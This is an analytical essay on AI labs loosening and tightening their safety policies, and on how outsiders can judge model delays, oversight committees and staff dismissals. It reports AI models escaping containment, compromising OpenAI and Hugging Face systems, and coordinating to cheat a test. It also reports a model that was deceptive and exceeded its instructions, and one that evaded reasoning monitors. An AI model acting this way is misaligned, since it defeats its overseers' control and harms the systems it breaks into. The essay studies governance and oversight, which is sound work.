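| OpenAI, April 2025: may reduce safeguards if a rival releases a risky model | Looser | Before any model was judged dangerous enough | Announced |
| Anthropic, May 2025: security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Looser | Eight days before first use | Announced as minor |
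| Anthropic, February 2026: pause pledge depends on rivals | Looser | As a threshold became hard to rule out | Announced |
| Anthropic, April 2026: Trust approves outside reviewers | Tighter | Before any review was compulsory | Announced |
| Anthropic, July 2026: narrows a threshold for automated research | Looser | Four months before declaring it met | Announced |

### The lapses Anthropic reported

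The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic pledged to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as the research group GovAI recounts in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of the policy's versions. The entry for October 2024, when the second version took effect, describes four lapses during the first year. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some tests of models' ability to work on their own but had not amended the policy that specified them. Some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one subject, staff had not designed the tests to provide the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic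 judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk.

The lapses Anthropic disclosed almost certainly happened, because a company rarely gains by inventing its own failures. The disclosures are weaker evidence that nothing worse happened, because Anthropic reviewed itself and chose what to publish.

In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded by revising the rule. It doubled the testing interval, clarified which tests to use, and dropped the fixed safety margin. For the missing techniques, it mainly reported a change in practice, which was to start tracking such gaps. Anthropic explained that the three-month deadline had pushed teams to test often instead of improving their tests. This is plausible, and a delay of three days hardly matters. But a company that amends a rule whenever it breaks one can quickly return to compliance without changing what it does. The same revision reduced the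 board's role, because Anthropic decided that its best tests changed too often for directors to approve them in advance.

### A security rule changed eight days before use

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the company's safeguards. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard lists the kinds of thief that its defenses must stop. Until May 14, 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On that date, version 2.2 of the policy extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. In its report on the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out that the model needed them.

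Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting help with weapons from an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. The argument is reasonable, but a thief might take the weights for commercial reasons and then let them spread. Anthropic's reasoning also doesn't seem to depend on anything it learned after writing the old requirement.

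Anthropic revised the policy three times in the 611 days between its first version and the release of Claude Opus 4, and one revision came in the last eight days. If the dates had been random, the chance of that would have been only 4%. The timing looks suspicious, but it could also be innocent, because people read a rule most carefully when they are about to apply it. Anthropic had expected since its previous model that it might soon need ASL-3, so its staff had a reason to compare the standard with the defenses they had built. They may have found a clause that was needlessly broad, or one that they could not meet. To tell which, an outsider would need to know whether the defenses met the old standard on May 13.

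*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company probably does not meet even the new standard. That standard still covers corporate espionage teams, and the paper argues that these include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. This is an inference that an auditor should check, but it does not establish a breach.

In March 2025, Anthropic made a change that was easier to miss. It dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Under that promise, it would have had to publish its ASL-4 tests by the time it developed Claude Opus 4. The policy's changelog records the decision and Anthropic's reason for it, that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. The summary in Anthropic's list of policy versions mentions only the vaguer commitment that replaced the promise, to reconsider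 the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

At the time, the Trust had three trustees and had elected at most two of the five directors, so it could not have blocked either change through the board. Anthropic has not published the trustees' advice on the changes.

### The pause pledge becomes conditional

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced this commitment with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and with stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

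Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, which Anthropic must then match. It would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases but does not promise to.

Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quoted an executive as telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

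Competition is a hard reason to judge because it is both real evidence about whether pausing alone would help and the commercial pressure that the Trust exists to resist. A board could publish the same explanation whether it had weighed the evidence or given in to the pressure. The timing does little to show which happened. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. The old rule was therefore close to restricting Anthropic's work, but Anthropic was also learning how hard the rule was to apply.

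Earlier versions of the policy already allowed Anthropic to relax the pledge if rivals went ahead without similar safeguards. The rewrite added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also requires both the board and the Trust to approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that its models add little to the risk that other companies already create. The trustees can therefore veto a report that relies on an argument much like the one behind the rewrite, but the board need only consult them to remove that veto.

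Anthropic also sets itself public safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". One was to become at least as good at finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards as all the outsiders it pays to do this combined. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reported reaching this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Such goals may well produce more useful work than a pledge that nobody expects the company to keep, but missing one does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

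In February 2026 the Trust had probably elected three of the six directors, and those three could have forced a tie by all voting against the rewrite. Anthropic has not published the vote. On April 29, two weeks after announcing that the Trust had a majority on the board, Anthropic gave the trustees the right to request outside reviews of its risk reports, approve the reviewers, and receive regular briefings. The trustees may have used their new majority to ask for this, or the company may have offered it, knowing that investors would soon be reading about its governance.

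### A threshold Anthropic narrowed and then declared met

One threshold in the new policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as met if it sees or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation.

In five months, Anthropic twice revised its definition of doubling. In April 2026 it specified that progress itself had to double, which is harder to achieve than doubling researchers' productivity. In July it added that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. It explained that the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had been difficult to put into practice.

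Anthropic was close to the threshold by then. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 in its August risk report. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, saw the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

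On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models. This counts against the suspicion that it had narrowed the threshold's definition to avoid ever meeting it. But the IPO may explain the disclosure better than the Trust does, because investors can sue a company that misleads them when it sells shares. Zinner found the disclosure in an amended prospectus, with no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom.

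The February rewrite had also reduced the consequences of the admission. The old pledge would have required Anthropic to pause if it crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, crossing this threshold mainly commits Anthropic to planned security and monitoring work, and to outside review of any risk report that it redacts heavily.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI (2023) introduced its Preparedness Framework as a "living document" and rewrote it in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. The new version has no medium level and allows OpenAI to release a model with "High" capabilities if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

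This change loosens the policy less than it appears to, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the new requirements as stronger, but the company's own leaders decide whether safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of catastrophic risk, on the grounds that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review, argues that this reasoning is unconvincing and that OpenAI should at least keep studying the risk under the framework.

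The most contentious addition allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model that has High or Critical capabilities but lacks comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the reduction and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

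The reasoning resembles Anthropic's in 2026. If a dangerous capability is already widely available, one company's safeguards prevent less harm. But if every lab adopted this clause, they could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful lab. The clause is easier to monitor than most because OpenAI must announce any reduction, so an unannounced one would be a plain breach. OpenAI adopted the clause when it believed none of its models could yet pose severe risks, so the timing gives little reason to suspect it wanted to release a particular model. There is no public record of what the Safety and Security Committee thought of the clause.

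For models with Critical capabilities, the top level of its scale, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted at the time that the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

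OpenAI designated Astra as Critical before it had finished rewriting its safety framework. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. On August 18 it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and it made the designation two weeks later. As of September 28, it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for training runs, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

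OpenAI applied the threshold instead of redefining it to exclude Astra, which is somewhat reassuring. It also paused some of the work on the model. But the people the rule was supposed to constrain had to decide what it required after it had begun to apply to them, when they had the most to lose from a strict answer. Outsiders also cannot tell whether this partial pause amounted to the halt the framework called for.

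### The change xAI did not announce

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had dropped this status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. The change appeared in state records, but xAI had not announced it. One of Musk's lawyers still described xAI as a public benefit corporation in a court filing a year later.

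Public benefit status probably constrained xAI very little, since the duties it imposes are hard to enforce. The secrecy about dropping it matters more, because a weak legal duty restrains managers mostly through embarrassment, which requires someone to notice when they drop it. For 15 months, anyone who counted xAI among the labs with a public benefit duty was wrong. Outsiders should therefore check the state's register rather than rely on a company's description of itself.

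### Is every loosening a failure?

A working board would approve some loosenings of a safety policy and refuse others, so both the labs and many of their critics oversimplify. The critics treat any loosening as proof that the rules fail when they matter. The labs reply that nobody could have written good rules for these models in 2023, and that a sensible policy changes as people learn.

Suppose that half of the changes managers propose to loosen a safety policy are justified. A working board approves 90% of the justified changes and 20% of the rest, while a compliant board approves everything. About 82% of the changes the working board approves will be justified, compared with 50% for the compliant board. Seeing a justified change is therefore weak evidence that the board works, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Seeing an unjustified one is stronger evidence that the board is compliant,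 with a ratio of 2.75. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why an outsider has to judge the merits of each change and not just count the changes.

One way to judge a revision is by whether the stated reason depends on something the company learned after it wrote the rule. The longer testing interval easily meets this standard, because Anthropic had a year's experience with the shorter one. The pause rewrite partly meets it. Competition had intensified and governments had done less than Anthropic hoped, but the basic problem with pausing alone was just as clear in 2023. The insider change has the weakest justification, because Anthropic could have made the same argument when it first wrote the requirement. That makes it the most worrying of Anthropic's revisions, although it was one of the smallest.

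A policy that follows the evidence should also sometimes tighten at an inconvenient moment. Most of the labs' tightenings required little change when they made them. Anthropic, for example, began requiring itself to disclose redactions in its risk reports after its previous report had already disclosed them. In August 2026, however, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards. It cited the break-in at Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Directors who took the framework seriously would have wanted this response, but so would managers who needed to reassure customers and governments after the break-in.

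## When a lab delays a model, how can outsiders tell whether the mechanism caused it?

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models or training runs in 2026. A safety mechanism should sometimes cause a delay, but executives can also order one on their own initiative, or because a security breach or a government leaves them little choice. Outsiders who credit the mechanism must show that managers would have gone ahead without it. This is easier to examine at OpenAI, which has a committee with explicit power to stop releases.

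### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the committee on May 28, 2024, with Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman as its first members. OpenAI (2024) announced that the committee would make recommendations to the full board, which would make the decisions. Altman was OpenAI's chief executive, so he was helping to review his own work. He was still a member when OpenAI added Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, a few months later.

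Altman left the committee that September. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that the committee would become an independent oversight body with authority to delay launches. It would use this authority with the full board, so outsiders could not tell whether it could stop a release alone. By November 2025, Fortune (2025) described a four-member panel that could halt the release of a system it found unsafe.

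The attorneys general of California and Delaware had just made Kolter's committee one of their conditions for accepting OpenAI's restructuring. Although Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, he can attend meetings of the company's board. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join the committee as its second AI researcher, too late for the decisions OpenAI made in August.

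In the Fortune interview, Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders learned of its two formal requests for delay only when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit. The trial ended before the summer of 2026, so those requests must concern earlier models. They are evidence that the committee sometimes intervenes, but they can't explain OpenAI's delays that August and September.

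OpenAI's safety framework leaves decisions to the company's leaders, under the committee's oversight, so outsiders can assume that a delay announced in OpenAI's name was the leaders' decision unless there is evidence otherwise.

### The delays of 2026

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model practices tasks and learns from its scores.

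| Decision | Length | Stated reason | Who explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to approved organizations, April | Until a safer version in June | Skill at hacking | Anthropic |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models, announced in August | Two weeks; largest run held until August 28 | Break-in at Hugging Face; early evidence about Astra | OpenAI, in an unsigned post |
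| OpenAI delays GPT-6 Astra, August | Some weeks, until September 3 | The same events | OpenAI and a spokesperson |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its strongest models | September 20 to October 1 | A model got out of a restricted environment | OpenAI |
| OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra, September 28 | Permanent for that version | Deception; exceeding its instructions | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems |
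| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model, November 30 | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment | Dario Amodei, chief executive |

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations so they could use its hacking skill to repair their own software. The company was still cautious when it released the safer version. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said it was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

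The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards so that the tests would measure their full ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* that several agents had coordinated the attack to cheat on the test.

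OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it occurred, according to Fortune (2026). No committee could have responded during that week, however good its judgment or broad its powers. OpenAI said it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every test in which models used tools.

Once OpenAI knew, it stopped research jobs that let its most advanced models run code or use tools with internet access, and restarted them one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. Mia Glaese, who leads safety work there, told a reporter in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

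The September pause followed another escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on September 20 an internal research model found a gap in the filter meant to control its internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the arrangements that followed, in which frontier training has no live internet access and a central system can cut off a job within 35 seconds of a halt order.

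OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Jackson (2026) reported in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do. CBS News quoted OpenAI as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026).

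Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, saying that no incident had prompted it and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had improved its filters against misuse.

### Did anyone overrule the managers?

None of these announcements establishes that a committee, board or trust made the decision. Some of the decisions may not have been within the power of OpenAI's committee. Public descriptions of its authority mention stopping releases, but two of OpenAI's four decisions were pauses in training. The committee could certainly ask questions and make recommendations about those pauses, but outsiders can't assume it could have ordered them.

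The committee could have stopped GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI did not mention the committee in its posts of August 18, September 1 and September 3 about the model and the pauses. If the committee had demanded the delay, OpenAI would have had some reason to say so, to show the attorneys general that their terms were working. It would also have had reasons to keep quiet, including the confidentiality of the committee's work and the executives' wish to take the credit.

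Suppose an observer starts with a 30% chance that the committee forced the delay. The observer thinks OpenAI would have mentioned the committee 40% of the time if the committee had forced the delay, and 5% of the time if it had not. OpenAI's silence about the committee then lowers the probability to 21%. The three posts count as one piece of evidence because the same company chose what to put in all of them.

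Altman's statements suggest, but only weakly, that he supported slowing down. He told the UN Security Council on September 23 that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do so again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). At a staff meeting two weeks earlier, he had discussed pausing jointly with rival labs (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A chief executive who had lost an argument with the committee would be unlikely to tell the United Nations, and he would have even more reason to want his competitors to slow down too.

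The planned October date for GPT-6.1 Astra shows only what managers wanted before they saw the test results, so it isn't evidence that somebody stopped them from releasing the model. Jackson called the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI made it without a government or another lab. Jain, who explained it to journalists, is an employee, so the simplest reading is that the safety staff reported bad results and the executives accepted them. The committee may have been told, may have advised, or may have made clear months earlier that it would not accept such a model. If managers dropped the model because they expected the committee to refuse it, the mechanism worked, but the public record would be the same as if they had simply accepted the staff's results.

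Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain because it had no obvious trigger. In August, Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Amodei may have changed his mind over the next three months, or the directors may have pressed him. The safety framework may also have caused the delay, since Anthropic had told investors on November 10 that it met the framework's threshold for automated AI research, which commits it to further security work. The Trust could have influenced the decision only through its directors or by advising Amodei.

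### Stopping and starting again

A committee of part-time directors is too slow to stop anything in an emergency. OpenAI accepted this in August when it made its staff responsible for emergency pauses. Its monitoring system is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Fortune (2026) reported that if the safety, security and research teams cannot rule out a real problem in another 30 minutes, they must pause the work immediately. The September pause may have begun this way, without a decision by any executive or director.

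A committee has much more time to influence the restart than the pause, and commercial pressure is greatest then because everyone can see what the pause is costing. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, after putting new safety requirements in place. The research model got out of its restricted environment 23 days later. The escape may have been unrelated to that run, and it does not prove the restart was a mistake. But it makes the committee's part in approving the restart more worth examining than its part in the original pause. If the committee had reviewed the containment and found it adequate, the escape would raise doubts about its competence. If nobody had asked the committee, its power would have been irrelevant to one of the most important safety decisions of the year. A month after the restart, OpenAI itself argued that labs should have to produce structured safety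 documents before continuing such runs.

Releases also test the committee. When OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on sale, it disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Yet OpenAI had made monitoring one of its three main safeguards that summer. Astra was better at controlling the written reasoning that the monitors read and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. It sometimes evaded the monitors in tests that instructed it to do so.

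The release may have been justified anyway. OpenAI found Astra much more likely than its predecessor to respect security restrictions. In one test based on the Hugging Face incident, the older model tried to break into forbidden systems 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But the UK's AI Security Institute found, as Jackson reported, that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. A committee doing its job would have had to weigh the loss of monitorability against the gains before September 3, and outsiders who study only delays won't check whether it did.

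### Other reasons to delay

OpenAI had a commercial reason to pause after the break-in, because its models had compromised its own research systems. A company that cared only about money would also have paused to fix them. The two-week pause is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI puts safety first, let alone that its safety mechanism caused the pause. Keeping the largest run on hold for longer is somewhat better evidence that OpenAI prioritizes safety, because the company had already restored much of its other work by then.

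GPT-6.1 Astra was also a flawed product. Customers who give a model access to their files and accounts do not want it to exceed its instructions or mislead them about what it did. In *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Kobie (2026) reports that Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and "avoiding laziness" when the task gets hard. That trade-off concerns quality as much as safety, so dropping the model was at most a weak live test of the safety mechanism.

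A shortage of computing power may have made it easier for OpenAI to be cautious. Siddiqui reported on September 11 that demand for Astra had forced the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 monthly plan. A pause in training could free some chips for paying customers. No public evidence shows that this influenced the September pause, but an investigator should check how OpenAI used the computing power the pause freed.

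Staff pressure is a more likely cause, and there was certainly some. Siddiqui connected Altman's interest in a joint pause with resignations and public warnings from former researchers. The best-known appeal, a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", is difficult to use as evidence that employees pushed reluctant executives, because Axios reported in August that all the frontier companies had also signed it. The petition would suggest staff pressure if employees signed weeks before executives did, but would mostly show agreement if they signed together. Companies can also sign a call for everyone to slow down without being willing to slow down alone.

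The US government caused at least one interruption. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it kept them off the market until July 1 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). An observer who only counted the days Anthropic's best models were unavailable would wrongly attribute those 19 days to the company.

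The episode also complicates every later case, because managers can anticipate a government's reaction as well as a committee's. After June, any lab that released a dangerous model risked having to withdraw it. If an executive delays a model because the U.S. government might object, the company's charter didn't cause the delay. *OpenAI's Upcoming Astra Model Completes Voluntary U.S. Government Safety Review* reports that OpenAI also submitted Astra to a voluntary government review before release, and that review may account for some of the weeks of delay.

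Some people will suspect that labs delay models for publicity, since calling a product too dangerous to sell makes it sound powerful. This suspicion is most plausible when a company is about to sell shares, and OpenAI was considering a listing in 2026. Jackson took the suspicion seriously but noted that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems and that users were promising to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI also shelved the model the day before its annual developer conference, when a company seeking good publicity would have preferred to launch something. Anthropic announced its November delay at the end of the month in which it went public, too late to attract buyers for the shares it sold in the offering.

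### What a costly delay proves

A company that gives up something valuable is more likely to mean what it says than one that gives up nothing, and people usually make this point in reply to suspicions of this kind. But the length of a delay is a poor measure of how much the company loses, and the company's loss is different from the benefit to everyone else.

Anthropic's November delay illustrates the second difference. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of delay. This is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' work continue. If the estimate is right, the delay reduces risk mainly through what Anthropic does with the time.

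The estimate does not measure what Anthropic gave up. The company could lose customers if its next model arrives six weeks late, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. But it could lose very little if its researchers use that time to make the eventual training run more efficient. An outsider would need to know which outcome managers expected when they chose the delay.

OpenAI's costs are a little more visible. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security rules, a claim outsiders can't check. It also estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. A permanent expense like this is better evidence of commitment than a short pause, because the company must keep paying after news coverage ends. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* called commercial pressure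 the real test of whether such restraint would last.

But even a very expensive delay doesn't show who was responsible for it. This table uses invented percentages to compare three kinds of lab that an observer initially considers equally likely.

| Kind of lab | Chance of a costly delay | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers care little about safety, and the mechanism is weak | 10% | 33% | 8% |
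| Managers care about safety, and the mechanism is weak | 60% | 33% | 46% |
| Managers care little about safety, and the mechanism is strong | 60% | 33% | 46% |

After seeing the delay, the observer is 92% confident that the lab will make sacrifices for safety, up from 67%. If the lab had given up so little by delaying that the first kind of lab would have done the same half the time, the observer's confidence would have risen only to 71%. How much the lab gives up therefore matters a great deal in judging whether it will make sacrifices for safety, but doesn't help distinguish careful managers from a strong mechanism, which remain equally likely.

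Evidence of what managers wanted after they learned of the danger could show whether a delay came from a strong mechanism or from careful managers. Suppose an outsider obtained a dated record of OpenAI's executives asking to release GPT-6.1 Astra after they had read the alignment results. If careful managers would make such a request 2% of the time and careless ones 40% of the time, the record would favor the strong mechanism over careful managers by 20 to 1. A record of the executives canceling the model before the committee discussed it would favor careful managers, unless the executives canceled it because they expected the committee to refuse.

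## How much weight can accounts from staff bear?

Employees are often the only people outside the executive team who know what managers wanted before delaying a model. But employees choose what to reveal, and many own shares, have grievances or want to protect their reputations. For years, OpenAI also gave departing employees a strong financial reason to say nothing.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

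In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had required departing employees to promise never to criticize it and to keep that promise secret. If they refused to sign or broke the promise, OpenAI could cancel shares they had already earned. According to the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, anyone who publicly explained a resignation was probably giving up millions of dollars. OpenAI soon released former employees from the promise, and Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. But the threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out.

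A ban on criticism makes former employees' silence nearly useless as evidence. Suppose 20 people leave a lab, and each has a 15% chance of criticizing it if it neglects safety and a 3% chance if it does not. If they are free to speak, the chance that all 20 stay silent is about 4% for a negligent lab and 54% for a careful one, so silence is 14 times as likely if the lab is careful. If an exit agreement deters 14 of every 15 people who would have spoken, those chances rise to 82% and 96%, and silence is only 1.2 times as likely if the lab is careful. An observer who starts from even odds and hears no criticism should therefore be 93% confident that the lab is careful if it has no such agreement, but only 54% confident if it has one. Because OpenAI's agreements were secret, anyone reassured by its former employees' silence before 2024 was probably far too confident.

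Criticism means more from someone who defies such a ban. Jan Leike resigned that month as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems smarter than people. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024). He apparently accepted that he might lose his shares for saying this, which is good evidence that he believed it, though he could still have been wrong. His complaint also fits a fact that others could check. OpenAI had promised his team 20% of its computing power, and Obsolete's *End of an Era* cites a later Fortune report that the team never got it.

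### Weighing an account

An employee's account is most useful when it describes what the employee saw or did. A researcher can report that a test ended early but usually has to guess why an executive ended it. Very few employees know what OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's trustees discuss in private, so most staff accounts, even reliable ones, are evidence about managers rather than the governance mechanism.

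Outsiders can't easily judge what staff give up by speaking. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (爱范儿, 2026) reports that after one resignation in October 2026, a social media user proposed that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and have sold. This would help, since critics who still hold shares may lose money if readers believe them, while those who have sold everything give up little by speaking. But critics can also gain a new job or the approval of colleagues who share their views.

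Several witnesses add little if they share a source. Mira Murati's testimony and Ilya Sutskever's memo about Altman, for example, count as one account of the disputed safety review. One account with dates, names and messages that the company could disprove may be worth more than several vague ones. Observers should also ask who else saw the same events and was free to describe them, because colleagues' silence makes a lone critic less credible only if those colleagues could have spoken safely.

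### The October dismissals

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

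A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their version in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and cited their handling of sensitive information, but they disagree about most of the rest.

| Point | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on sensitive information | Still developing during the Hugging Face investigation | Clear | The written rules at the time |
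| Korbak's contact with METR | OpenAI told him in person that this was the reason; it was his job | Has not publicly linked the dismissals to METR | A record of the meeting |
| Balesni's work with other organizations | He removed sensitive details before sharing materials | He broke the rules; no details given | The materials he shared |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | Authorized for recruiting; she reported opening a sensitive email by accident | She broke the rules; no details given | Her messages to the executive and the IT department |
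| Motive | Balesni believes they put safety ahead of the company's short-term interests | Not about safety concerns or speaking out | How OpenAI treated similar breaches by other staff |

OpenAI's refusal to give details is weak evidence against the company, because employers often withhold them for privacy or legal reasons. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, accepted that safety researchers should not be free to reveal any technical secret. But he argued that the kind of information they reveal matters, 爱范儿 reported. Someone could break the same policy by leaking a model's design or by describing a safety problem to an outside expert.

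On October 29, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about the dismissals. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organization Redwood Research. The three say they never gave confidential information to outsiders. People might use disappearing messages to hide a leak or out of ordinary caution, as Sutskever did when he sent his memo to OpenAI's directors in 2023. The setting also deletes messages that could have shown whether the researchers leaked confidential information.

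The firing of a safety researcher soon after they objected to something is weak evidence of retaliation on its own, because objecting is part of the job and almost any who are fired will have done it recently. In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow AI erotica on ChatGPT. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The best evidence of a pretext would be that OpenAI had tolerated the same conduct from people outside the safety teams.

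Even justified dismissals can discourage others from speaking. Staff who cannot tell which conversations might get them fired will probably talk less, and their silence will then be weaker evidence that they have no concerns.

### Did the oversight bodies respond?

The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the internal Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations.

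This created a rare public test of those bodies. Outsiders know what the researchers asked, when, and of whom, so they can check whether any of the three acknowledged the letter, investigated the dismissals or published a finding. None is known to have done any of these. The company itself replied the next morning, defending the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

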